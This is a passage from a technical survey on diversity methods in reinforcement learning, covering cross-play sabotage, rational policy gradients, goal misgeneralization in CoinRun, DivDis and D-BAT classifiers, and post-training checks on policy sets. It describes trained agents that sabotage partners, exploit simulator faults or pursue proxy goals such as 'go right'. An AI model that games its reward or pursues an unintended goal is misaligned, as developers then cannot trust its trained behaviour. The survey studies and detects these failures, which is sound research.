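The two sensible conventions are A with C and B with E. Each earns 1 in self-play, and mixed pairs earn 0. If the first convention replaces C with D, its self-play return falls to 0.9, but one of the mixed pairs now earns −1. With a cross-play weight of 0.25, the total score for the set rises from 2 to 1.9 + 0.25 = 2.15, even though D is worse than C whatever the other player does. Mixing histories has no effect because the players have no history when they choose.

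Lauffer and colleagues therefore require every policy to be rational, in the sense that it must be a best response to at least one possible partner. D fails this test, since C earns 0.1 more with A and 1 more with B. For a set of m policies, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi_1^M,\dots,\pi_m^M}\;\sum_i\Big(J(\pi_i,\pi_i)-\frac{\lambda}{m-1}\sum_{j\ne i}J(\pi_i,\pi_j)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_i\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi_i^M)$$

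where BR(π) is the set of best responses to π. Each policy πᵢ has a training partner πᵢᴹ, called a manipulator, and learns mainly to earn as much as possible with it. Only the manipulators pursue diversity. A manipulator works out how its own behaviour will change the policy's next update, then adjusts that behaviour so that the updated policies do well in self-play and badly in cross-play. It could, for instance, collect only red coins, so that its policy learns to collect red ones too. After training, the manipulators are no longer needed. This method is the rational policy gradient, or RPG.

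The rationality condition alone would still allow some handshakes. A cook that blocks the kitchen after a failed handshake can be a best response to a partner that always completes the handshake, because that partner never triggers the blocking. RPG also trains the policies to cooperate with each other, giving this objective a small weight (0.1 in Overcooked and 0.15 in STORM). Lauffer and colleagues added it so that the policies would not meet completely unfamiliar partners in cross-play, but it also gives the policies a reason to cooperate in cross-play.

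### The plate dispenser and the coin game

Lauffer and colleagues compared RPG with CoMeDi and with plain adversarial diversity, which uses the same kind of objective without a repair. The table shows the returns in Cramped Room.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| RPG | 240 | 240 |

In the recorded games, the agents trained with CoMeDi and adversarial diversity stood in front of the plate dispenser, so their partners could not finish a dish. The resulting low cross-play scores can be mistaken for evidence of incompatible conventions. RPG's policies cooperated perfectly. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen contains very little real diversity, which fits their earlier finding that success in Overcooked requires only trivial coordination.

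Another of their experiments suggests a narrower conclusion. They took a fixed self-play policy for the same kitchen, Cramped Room, which has a return of 240 when paired with itself, and used RPG to search for a rational partner that would do badly with it. The partner they found reduced the return to 4.6. The fixed policy relies on the cooks passing each other clockwise, but this partner moves counterclockwise. Rigid policies can therefore clash over at least one convention in Cramped Room. RPG's two policies may avoid such clashes partly because they trained together a little. RPG's cross-play was also imperfect in more complicated kitchens that allow several solutions.

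The finding still casts doubt on other results from this kitchen. Loo and colleagues trained eight policies there with their method, XPM-WM, and report averages of 10.23 dishes in self-play and 0.43 in cross-play. They treat this gap as a sign of diversity, but they did not measure sabotage in Overcooked, so blocking could account for part of the gap.

In STORM, two agents with a limited field of view collect red and green coins on a grid. When they meet, the game draws coins from their collections, and each agent earns a point if the colours match. RPG's two policies learned to prefer different colours, which lowered cross-play return. It stayed positive because the agents began with different colours, then detected the mismatch and picked up a matching coin. CoMeDi reduced cross-play return to zero.

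A return of zero could still result from rigid habits, so Lauffer and colleagues added a way to do active harm. Both agents now lose 0.1 for every step that either spends in the top left square. CoMeDi soon learned to enter the square in cross-play and collected a large negative return. RPG avoided it in both self-play and cross-play. Mixed-play evidently failed here. The reason is uncertain, but Lauffer and colleagues suspect that STORM contains choices like D in the matrix game, which reduce returns slightly in self-play and greatly in cross-play.

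### Competence in every state

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to work with unfamiliar partners by generating partners that expose its weaknesses. It scores each partner by regret, the return the partner could achieve with its best possible teammate minus its return with the agent. Rewarding a high best return from the start of the game does not prevent sabotage, because a partner can still play badly in states it reaches only with the agent. *ROTATE* therefore also calculates regret from states in the middle of games, and rewards the partner if some teammate could still do well from there.

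The researchers tested this in a game of up to five rounds with three actions. Two players earn 1 when both choose H or both choose T, and nothing when one chooses H and the other T. If either chooses S, both lose 1 and the game ends. Players can face 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 possible histories when choosing an action, including the empty one. A partner trained only on regret measured from the start of the game chose S with probability near 1 after more than a third of these histories. ROTATE's partner chose S with probability near zero after all of them.

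This requirement differs from the rationality condition of Lauffer and colleagues. Wang and colleagues point out that a best response to one partner may still commit sabotage in states that this partner never visits, and that a competent policy need not be a best response to anyone. They also define sabotage by the training objective, since behaviour alone can be ambiguous. In their example, a kitchen robot stops for the rest of the episode if someone comes too close. It may have learned this from a safety rule, or because stopping lowers the return of unfamiliar partners.

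### Where mixed-play suffices and what RPG costs

Mixed-play remains effective in some tasks. Loo and colleagues trained sets of eight policies for a game in which two moving points have to meet at one of four places. Leaving the area ends the episode, so a policy can easily sabotage the game by leaving. LIPO's agents left in 59% of cross-play episodes on average, compared with 9% for CoMeDi, which uses mixed-play. CoMeDi's first six policies never left the area, but the seventh did so in 17.5% of episodes and the eighth in 57%. New conventions may have become harder to find because there were only four places to meet. Counting exits also misses sabotage that happens inside the area.

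Their own variant, XPM-Sim, reduced the figure to 1.1%. It simulates self-play from every state that cross-play reaches, while mixed-play uses one switching point per episode. The simulation requires a model of the game, which is easy to obtain for moving points and harder elsewhere. XPM-Sim also had a lower self-play return than CoMeDi (21.50 against 30.67).

Mixed-play adds little computation to methods that reduce cross-play. According to Loo and colleagues, with m policies in the set and b episodes per batch, LIPO needs bm episodes per update and CoMeDi needs b(m + 1). RPG needs much more computation. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, adversarial diversity took about twice as long as ordinary training because it trains two policies, and RPG took three times as long again. RPG's gradient estimates are noisy, so it needs large batches, and there is no proof that training ends with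 rational policies. Lauffer and colleagues tested it only on reduced versions of Hanabi with three or four colours, so their results are not directly comparable with ADVERSITY's.

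## How a degenerate policy passes for an alternative hypothesis

A reward often fits several goals, and the training score cannot show which of them an agent has learned. Researchers can use a diverse set of policies to list the possible goals. They may then see a risk that does not exist if the set includes a degenerate policy, or miss a real risk if the set leaves out a relevant policy.

### The coin at the end of the level

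The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

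Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts capably in a new environment but appears to pursue an unintended goal, so it earns little reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible.

The share of coins collected partly hides the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent the same way, and it got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. But a script that only moves right and jumps at random got the coin in 55.50%, so the agent may have picked up most of its coins in passing. A recorded run is clearer evidence, because in it the agent jumps against the right-hand wall while the coin lies behind the agent.

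### From a diversity score to a goal

Suppose a diversity method trains ten policies on levels with the coin at the end, and the set gets a high score. Treating one of the policies as an alternative hypothesis takes four steps: its score must differ from the ordinary policy's, its behaviour must differ, its goal must differ, and ordinary training must have been able to produce that goal. For each step, the table gives invented policies that fail it.

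| Step | Policies that break it | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The scores differ | Nine copies run right and a tenth stays at the start, which raises the average distance for the whole set | An outlier hides copies |
| The behaviour differs | One policy presses "jump" in mid-air, where the button does nothing, and another does not | Duplicate actions |
| The goal differs | One policy jumps over a monster and another waits for it to pass, but both run to the wall wherever the coin is | Different means to the same goal |
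| Ordinary training could have produced the goal | A policy gets the coin at the right-hand end but jumps into lava if the coin is anywhere else | Sabotage |

Jumping over a monster and waiting for it are useful alternatives for someone who wants a choice of tactics. They mislead only when someone reads the set as a list of goals. A near-optimality constraint can lead to the same mistake because it allows a policy to lose some return, which the policy can do by hopping on the spot before it goes for the coin. Hopping then looks like a goal, although the policy hops only because of the diversity bonus.

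A policy that never leaves the start is easier to exclude than the lava policy, because it does not fit the training reward. The lava policy fits the reward perfectly and behaves consistently differently from the other policies. A diversity bonus can produce it if diversity is measured on levels with moved coins, since dying at once is very different from going right. Ordinary training on levels with the coin at the end gives the agent no reason to learn to die when the coin is moved.

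### One passing route that outscored four

The best documented case of a misleading score comes from simulated football. Fu and colleagues at first judged their football policies by state entropy, which they also used for StarCraft. To compute it, they pooled the states visited by all the policies in a set and used each state's distance to its nearest neighbours to estimate how widely the states were spread. In one counter-attack experiment, four policies trained with the kernel method used four distinct passing strategies and scored 0.0378. Four plain runs with different seeds kept passing the ball to the same player but scored higher, at 0.0397.

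Fu and colleagues discovered the problem while watching the replays. Players in this scenario stand close together, so an extra pass may hardly change the state, while shooting from a different position can change it a lot. The researchers therefore switched to counting passing routes, based on the order in which players are nearest to the ball. The averages over three training runs show how much the choice of score matters.

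| Sets of four policies | State entropy | Distinct passing routes |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts with new seeds | 0.039 | 1.7 |
| Kernel over states | 0.037 | 3.3 |
| Method of Masood and Doshi-Velez | 0.036 | 2.3 |
| Method of Zhou and colleagues | 0.034 | 2.0 |
| Learned distance between states | 0.031 | 3.0 |

Restarts rank first by state entropy and last by passing routes. The gaps in entropy are small, so the exact order may be partly due to chance, but a useful score should have ranked the kernel method above the restarts.

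The restarts could differ in their shooting positions, which could have counted as a real difference in the ice hockey tests of Fuchs and colleagues. It was irrelevant to Fu and colleagues, who were interested in teamwork. The case also concerns only what can be inferred about behaviour from a score. All the policies were trained to score goals, so even four distinct passing routes would serve the same objective.

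### Differences outside the training levels

Two policies with different goals can behave identically throughout training. In levels with the coin at the end, a policy whose goal is to reach the coin and one whose goal is to go right may press the same buttons at every step. Their behavior differs only in levels absent from training. Comparing policies only on the states they visit removes meaningless differences elsewhere, but it would also give this pair a distance of zero and discard the alternative that the search was meant to find.

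Counting every difference outside training is no better. The route along the top and right edges of the five-by-five grid leaves 16 cells unvisited. If a policy can choose "right" or "down" in each of them, 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies follow this route. An agent placed in one of the unvisited cells would either reach the goal or get stuck against the bottom edge, so hardly any of these differences suggests another goal.

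It therefore matters which unfamiliar situations the comparison includes. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a definition for levels. Let R be the true goal, R̃ a proxy such as "go right", and V the expected return in level θ. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing, with a margin of C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal:

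$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\not\subseteq\;\big\{\pi:\;V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\ge \max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C\big\}$$

Moving the coin does not always create a distinguishing level. If the coin lies in a narrow passage on the only way to the right-hand end, any agent that goes right will collect it. If it lies on a ledge above the path, an agent can reach the end without it.

The definition helps to decide which differences to keep, but it assumes that someone already has a proxy in mind. A search for unknown goals has to try many changes to the levels to find which ones separate the policies. For a simple game, a language model can suggest what to change. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, described a maze task to GPT-4 Turbo and gave it sample runs in which the mouse's cheese was always in or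 near the upper right corner. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the cheese and its location could not be told apart. Goals suggested this way require no diversity bonus, so jitter cannot be among them, but the suggestions do not show that a policy would learn those goals.

### Classifiers that disagree on unlabelled data

Supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, has the same problem. If all the cows in the training images stand on grass and all the camels on sand, a classifier can be right every time by looking at the background. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method called DivDis that trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head has to label the training images correctly. On a second set of images without labels, which might include cows in the desert, the heads should make different predictions.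 The network minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

where 𝓛 is the error of head fᵢ on the training labels, I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions ŷ on the unlabelled images, and p(y) is the expected share of each label.

Lee and colleagues use the unlabelled images to decide which differences outside training count. They treat classifiers that agree on all of these images as equivalent, even if the classifiers would disagree on others. In the coin game, levels where the coin has been moved and there is no reward could serve the same purpose.

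DivDis trains its heads to make independent predictions rather than opposite ones, because a head that reverses every answer of another head uses exactly the same features. If both labels are equally common, the mutual information is log 2 whether two heads are identical or opposite, and it is zero when they agree on half of each predicted class. But independence also has a degenerate solution, since a head that labels every unlabelled image "cow" has zero mutual information with any other head. The last term in the objective penalises this by pulling each head's share of "cow" labels towards the expected share.

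Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images of land birds and water birds whose backgrounds always matched the bird in training. They used 16 labels from the new data to choose the better of two heads. The chosen head was right 82.4% of the time on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Choosing between two independently trained networks gave 36.0%, because neither had learned to classify images by the bird well enough.

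Another method, D-BAT, trains a second model to contradict the first on the unlabelled data. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, use the penalty

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model assigns to class 0. If both models give the same class a probability of 0.99, the penalty is about 3.9. If they choose opposite classes with that confidence, it is 0.02.

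Suppose that colour and shape both predict the label in training, and the first model uses colour. On an unlabelled image with a new combination of colour and shape, the second model can predict a different label from the first by using shape. In a test with coloured digits, this raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2%. The gain depends on which unlabelled images are used. When Pagliardini and colleagues paired digits with pictures of cars and trucks, ordinary training reached 50%, no better than guessing. D-BAT reached 73.3% with unlabelled images from the test distribution but only 58.0% with pictures of other objects.

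The second model can also take a shortcut if it can tell the training images from the unlabelled ones. It can then copy the first model's answers on the training images and reverse them on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning another feature. The lava policy works the same way, since it only has to detect that the coin is not at the end and then do something unlike the other policies.

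Even without that shortcut, a method can require the wrong amount of disagreement. If ten of 100 unlabelled images of cows and camels have swapped backgrounds, a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background disagree on only those ten, but D-BAT also penalises agreement on the other 90. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) analyses a simplified case with balanced unlabelled data, where the two rules disagree on half the examples. D-BAT's second model then becomes the exact opposite of the first, although this contradicts the training labels. A sequential version of DivDis finds the intended rule in this case, but only because the data are balanced. Requiring a minimum distance between policies carries a similar risk, because nobody knows in advance how far apart the real alternatives are.

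Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to the coin game, using reward functions in place of policies. Their company's proprietary algorithm, ACE, analysed images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without any reward information, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person can choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. They had ACE produce two hypotheses in a game with two well-known ones, so the test does not show how many spurious goals the method would produce elsewhere.

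### Does the policy pursue any goal?

One way to separate hypotheses from noise is to keep only policies that competently pursue something in unfamiliar levels. Langosco and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They compare the probability of a run τ if the policy is an agent pursuing some goal R with its probability if the policy is a "device" d that follows a rule without optimising anything:

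$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior weight of each goal or device. In a small grid world where any accessible square could be the goal, one policy kept going to the place where the goal had been in training. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. It gave a probability of only 0.0674 for another policy, which had memorised a path and got stuck when its starting point changed.

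This test would remove a policy that only jitters or wanders in levels with moved coins. It may not remove the lava policy, which can head for the lava as competently as another policy heads for the coin. The result depends on which goals are on the list. If the list had no limits, every policy would pass, because one can always write a function that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes. Langosco and colleagues say that sensible weights for the goals are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

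Requiring strict competence can also exclude a genuine finding. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests, which requires keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. This behavior was hardly competent, but it came from ordinary training and shows something about what the agent had learned.

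Competent behaviour doesn't identify the goal either. An agent that runs to the end of a coin level may be trying to go right or to reach the wall there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "go right". But the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. The policy and critic from a single training run had therefore learned different proxies, and comparing policies would have revealed only the policy's.

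### What ordinary training could have produced

A goal may fit the reward even if training would never reach it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if distinguishing levels make up no more than a share ε of the training levels, some policy within ε of the best training return pursues the proxy in deployment at the expense of the true goal. With returns between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.02, such a policy exists whenever distinguishing levels make up at most 2% of the training levels. They stress that the theorem concerns what is possible. It does not describe inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions to others.

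In experiments with the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. A policy that always goes right would still have earned nearly the full return, yet training mostly moved away from it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find them anywhere.

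However, requiring that ordinary training produced a goal would be too strict. When the coin was always at the end, Langosco and colleagues saw the same tendency to go right across several random seeds. The rule would therefore exclude "get the coin", even though it fits those levels just as well and is the intended goal. It seems more sensible to accept a goal if a modest change, such as another network or a few different levels, can lead to it without diversity pressure. "Get the coin" passes this test because randomizing the coin's position in a few levels is enough. The lava policy fails it because training would have to give the agent a reason to seek death.

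Exploits of simulator faults meet this condition more easily than sabotage, since ordinary optimisers often find them. It is less clear whether they reveal another goal. Suppose a gap in the floor lets the agent drop through and land next to the coin. If the coin moves and the agent uses another such gap to reach it, the exploit is a new means to the same goal. If a bug counts the coin twice, the exploit earns more than the intended behaviour, which suggests that the reward is faulty. Langosco and colleagues treat faulty rewards as a separate problem, because an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained for. But if developers close the gap and the agent keeps jumping at the spot instead of walking to the coin, it has learned a rule of its own, and the exploit belongs on the list of hypotheses.

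### When every policy looks the same

The opposite error is to conclude from a set of similar policies that the reward allows only one solution. In the coin game, repeated training runs produce policies that go right, so a user could easily believe that the levels allow only that solution. The similarity is weak evidence, because independent runs are biased toward the same easily learned features. Lee and colleagues trained two bird classifiers independently, and they failed for this reason.

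A diversity method can find even fewer alternatives than restarts. In the football corner task, Fu and colleagues trained four policies with SMERL, and in every run all four used the same strategy. Restarts found two strategies on average. In the three-against-one attack, SMERL found an average of 1.3 strategies, about half as many as restarts. Someone who had tried only SMERL might have concluded that the corner task has one solution.

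Even a successful search gives only a lower limit on the number of strategies, because four policies can show at most four. When Fu and colleagues trained ten policies in the three-against-one attack, the search using the learned distance found more strategies. It found a "one-two" in every run, in which a player passes to a teammate and gets the ball back behind the defender. The other methods never found it.

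Similar policies may also be the correct result. Lee and colleagues point out that the heads of DivDis will not differ if only one function fits the training data. A failed search can also return similar policies, so their similarity does not show whether the search failed. When joint training missed landmarks in the navigation test, Fu and colleagues could recognise the failure because they had placed the landmarks themselves.

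## Checks on a set of policies after training

The landmark test came with a list of correct solutions, but few tasks do, so users usually have to test the policies themselves. The checks below are for users who want to treat a set of policies as a list of alternative hypotheses. They are ordered roughly from fastest to slowest, so that the slow checks are run only on policies that passed the fast ones.

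### A minimum return for every policy

Requiring a minimum return during training can exclude strategies that someone might want to study. But a minimum is justified when the set of policies serves as a list of alternative hypotheses, because every hypothesis must fit the training reward.

The floor should be a fraction of the return from ordinary training. Using a fraction of the best return in the set is risky, because a policy that exploits a simulator fault can push the floor above all the legitimate policies. The floor must also apply to each policy separately, because an average over the set does not show which policy failed. In the three-against-one football attack, the four policies that Fu and colleagues trained with their learned distance won 82% of games on average. The fourth policy won 63.6% on average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points.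 Those figures fit two runs at about 95% and one in which the policy almost never won. Ordinary training gave a 92% win rate, so with a floor at 90% of that, or 82.8%, the fourth policy would pass in two runs and fail in the third.

Filtering out policies with low returns requires no new rollouts if the returns are already recorded. The filter removes policies that no longer perform the task, but not copies, saboteurs or simulator exploits that score well. It can also remove a policy with a real alternative strategy that it performs poorly because its training ended too early.

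### Fresh random seeds

A policy can also pass the floor by luck. Suppose 100 policies each have a true average return of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 from one episode to the next. If each runs once, the best score is about 125 on average. If the policy with that score runs again under new random seeds, which change the starting position and any noise, its new scores average 100.

The problem is well known in evolutionary algorithms, and it also affects MAP-Elites, which keeps the best policy it has seen for each cell of its grid of behaviours. Luck can affect the measured behaviour as well as the measured return. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensor error that records a robot walking on four legs as walking on three. No genuine three-legged gait is as fast, so the mislabelled gait replaces the genuine one in the cell.

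Flageat, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*, used MAP-Elites to find policies that take the four-legged Ant to different places, dividing its possible final positions into 10,000 cells. They then ran each stored policy 50 more times and built a corrected archive from the average positions and returns. The number of filled cells and the total score over all cells each fell by up to 80%.

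In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) re-evaluated archives from MAP-Elites and random generation on a two-legged walker, and found that MAP-Elites did worse. They explain that MAP-Elites keeps trying small variations of its stored policies until one of them has a lucky run. They also cite an earlier finding that the algorithm favours policies whose behaviour varies a lot between runs, because such policies can land in several cells. Noise can therefore produce degenerate diversity even when the diversity measure has no flaw, since ten copies of one erratic policy may fill ten cells.

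MAP-Elites is an extreme case because it selects from a huge number of single runs. In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) studied a version that improves half of its new policies with gradients, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Every method they tested scored lower after 50 re-runs, but the return of this version's best policy fell by less than 20% on all four simulated robots and by less than 5% on two. A dozen policies trained with gradients should therefore lose less than a MAP-Elites archive, although keeping the best snapshot from each training run also selects for luck.

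The number of re-runs depends on the precision required. With a standard deviation of 10, averaging 50 runs gives a standard error of 1.4, and averaging 512, the number Flageat and Cully chose, gives 0.44. Twelve policies would therefore take 600 or 6,144 episodes, which is little compared with training, but 10,000 policies would take 500,000 episodes even at 50 runs each.

Averages can hide erratic behaviour. If a robot turns left in half of its runs and right in the other half, its average final position is straight ahead, where it never goes. Counting how often the re-runs land in the same cell is safer. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, use the probability of landing in the same cell as a training objective to repair unreliable policies and fill neighbouring cells. They report that this raised the quality and coverage of archives by at least 50%.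 But according to Flageat, Huber and colleagues, the method needs about ten times as many evaluations as others, so removing an unreliable policy takes much less computation than repairing it.

Flageat and Cully found that trying to avoid the problem by running every candidate several times during the search can hurt exploration. They suspect that this removes early, unsteady policies that would have led to better ones. *Extract-QD Framework* instead uses a quarter of its evaluations to re-run policies already in the archive.

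Re-evaluation does not remove useless differences that recur reliably, such as jitter. It can also penalize real strategies that are sensitive to their starting conditions. Flageat and Cully mention that if the wrong leg starts in a high position, hopping robots are more likely to fall than robots that use both legs equally.

### Smoothed and altered actions

A user can check whether two trained policies differ only in their actions by passing those actions through a smoothing filter. The filter leaves the policies themselves unchanged, whereas a smoothness penalty changes how a policy learns. If the filtered actions are nearly the same and both policies still produce the same behaviour as before, the policies differed only in jitter.

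Exchanging actions between policies can reveal duplicate actions and idle players, which a filter does not detect. In football, policy A could control the whole team except for one distant defender, who follows policy B. If the passes and results stay the same over many games, the difference in that defender's actions does not matter. The number of games needed grows quickly with the number of policies. Twelve policies form 66 pairs, so with eleven players and 50 games per exchange, testing every pair takes 36,300 games. It therefore makes sense to test only the pairs whose actions differ most.

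Random changes to actions test whether a behaviour survives small errors, but they also penalise strategies that need precision. If a strategy depends on 50 exact actions and each has a 10% chance of being replaced by a wrong one, only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of runs remain intact. With a 1% chance, about 60% do. Filters have a similar effect. The filter for the 1 kg mass, for example, adds a delay of 22 steps, which is too long for a jump that must begin within five.

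A policy that fails this check should therefore get a milder test before being removed. Another option is to train it briefly with the filter in place. If it recovers the same behaviour with smooth actions, the strategy did not depend on the jitter.

### Restarts without a diversity bonus

Comparing a diversity method with restarts shows whether the method added anything. For a fair comparison, both need the same number of policies, the same amount of training and the same checks afterwards. Fu and colleagues gave all their methods the same number of simulation steps. The table shows the total number of distinct strategies in three sets of four policies, calculated from their averages.

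| Football task | Restarts | Kernel over states | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Counter-attack | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Corner | 6 | 8 | 9 |

On the easiest task, each version of the method found only one more strategy than restarts did, and the policies trained with the learned distance won fewer games than ordinary ones. The difference in the number of strategies was larger on the tasks with full teams, but three runs are too few to measure it well.

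Sets of four policies also leave little room to improve on restarts. Fu and colleagues' method had a clearer advantage over older diversity methods with ten policies, but they report no result for ten restarts, so it is unclear how much of that gain restarts alone would give.

Restarts also provide evidence about individual policies. If a run without the diversity bonus arrives at the same behaviour, the bonus cannot be the cause. Failing to find the behaviour in such runs is weaker evidence that the bonus is the cause. If ordinary training reaches a strategy in one run out of ten, twelve restarts will all miss it with probability 0.9¹² ≈ 28%, and thirty will all miss it with probability 4%. Varying the network or a few of the training levels between restarts helps reach more of the plausible alternatives.

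This check at least doubles the compute needed for training, but restarts can run in parallel, while a sequential diversity method trains one policy after another. If the simulator has a fault, restarted policies may also exploit it, so a behaviour that appears twice is not necessarily legitimate.

### A measure that training did not use

Training raises the diversity score it optimizes in whatever way is easiest, so a high score is weak evidence of meaningful diversity. For their humanoid, Fu and colleagues excluded joint torques from the inputs to their diversity measure and used them only to evaluate the finished policies. This made the evaluation more independent of that measure, but jitter could still affect the results.

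Their passing-route measure for football is further removed from the training objective. They take a game that the policy won and record the attacker nearest to the ball at each step. They discard steps where that player is more than 0.03 away in the game's coordinates, because the ball is then usually in flight. Finally, they merge repeated entries, so 7, 7, 9, 9, 9, 10 becomes the route 7–9–10. Two policies count as the same strategy only if their routes are identical.

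The game also records which player has the ball, but Fu and colleagues found this record very inaccurate when they compared it with the replays. Their own calculation can also be wrong. If the ball flies close to player 8 on its way from 7 to 9, the route 7–9–10 is recorded as 7–8–9–10 and counted as a new strategy.

A policy may also vary its route between wins, but Fu and colleagues describe the calculation for a single winning game. If a policy plays 7–9–10 in 60% of its wins and 7–10 in the other 40%, two of its wins have different routes with probability 2 · 0.6 · 0.4 = 48%. Comparing how often each policy uses each route over, say, 50 wins would avoid counting such a policy twice.

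Computing the routes takes little time, but someone has to know the task well enough to design the measure. The route measure misses runs without the ball and differences in shooting position, and policies that never win have no route. It is also best to choose the measure before seeing any results, because a researcher who can try several may end up with the one that favours their own method. Fu and colleagues had a sound reason for switching to routes, since the state-entropy scores did not match the replays, but they switched after seeing those results.

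### Distinguishing levels

Two policies may pursue the same goal even if they differ on every measure, or different goals even if they look alike in training. To find out whether they share a goal, a user has to run them in distinguishing levels, where the intended goal and another goal require different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" generally lead to different places.

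One such level may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels "possibly" distinguishing, because some policies that pursue the wrong goal may still do well in them. Suppose the cheese is one move up and one move left of the mouse, and the corner is two moves up and two moves left. Four of the six shortest routes to the corner pass through the cheese, so a mouse that ignores the cheese and picks one of the six at random still finds it in two thirds of its runs. In five such levels with independent choices, it finds all five cheeses with a probability of about 13%.

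A user who does not know which other goals to expect can search for levels with high regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the return it misses compared with the best possible policy for that level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

If the cheese is worth 1 and there is no discount, a mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when the cheese is somewhere off its route. A search for high regret therefore finds levels that distinguish going to the corner from going to the cheese, without anyone naming "go to the corner" first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use such a search to choose training levels, but it can also be used to test trained policies. It requires an estimate of the best possible return in each level.

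Their approach assumes that developers can train in levels that distinguish the goals, and that the reward is reliable there. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. A check after training doesn't need a reward, because it only involves watching where two policies go. Both methods still require someone to be able to create the levels. If both goals lead to the same behaviour in every level available before deployment, the test cannot separate them.

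High regret can also mean that a level is too difficult. Mazouni and colleagues describe a software testing approach that can help here by running the policy in an easier version of the same situation. A policy that solves the original but fails the easier version has a fault, because difficulty cannot explain the failure. In the coin game, for instance, one could remove a monster from a level and change nothing else.

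Mazouni and colleagues also mention running several networks on the same input and looking for disagreement. Applied to a set of policies, this method could pick out levels for closer study. In their own search for failures, they removed all randomness from the simulator so that each starting situation had a single outcome. Disagreements found in such a simulator need re-runs with the randomness restored.

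This check can reveal a saboteur, such as the policy that jumps into lava when the coin has moved, but it cannot prove that the behaviour is sabotage. To prove that, the user has to go back to restarts with slightly different training levels and see whether any produces the same behaviour. The runs themselves need few resources, and most of the effort goes into designing the levels.

### A corrected or second simulator

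A quick test for physics errors is to halve the simulator's time step while keeping the policy's decision rate the same. For a limb that swings about three times a second, reducing the step from 0.01 s to 0.005 s cuts the Euler method's false energy gain over one second from 50-fold to about sevenfold. A policy that relies on this false energy should therefore slow down sharply, while an ordinary walk should hardly change.

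Shorter steps do not fix errors in collision code or levels with missing walls. For those, developers need a corrected simulator or a second one built independently. Building a good second simulator for a complicated robot can cost more than all the other checks together, and it may still share assumptions with the first. If both model friction in the same wrong way, comparing them will not reveal the error.

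A policy's return can drop in the new simulator because the policy exploited a fault in the old one, or just because it was tuned to the old friction. Running the ordinary policy in both simulators gives a reference. If its return falls by 10% and another policy's falls by 80%, the second policy probably relied on something that the new simulator lacks. Briefly retraining the second policy in the new simulator can then show whether it returns to the same behaviour without the fault.

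### Judges who do not know the scores

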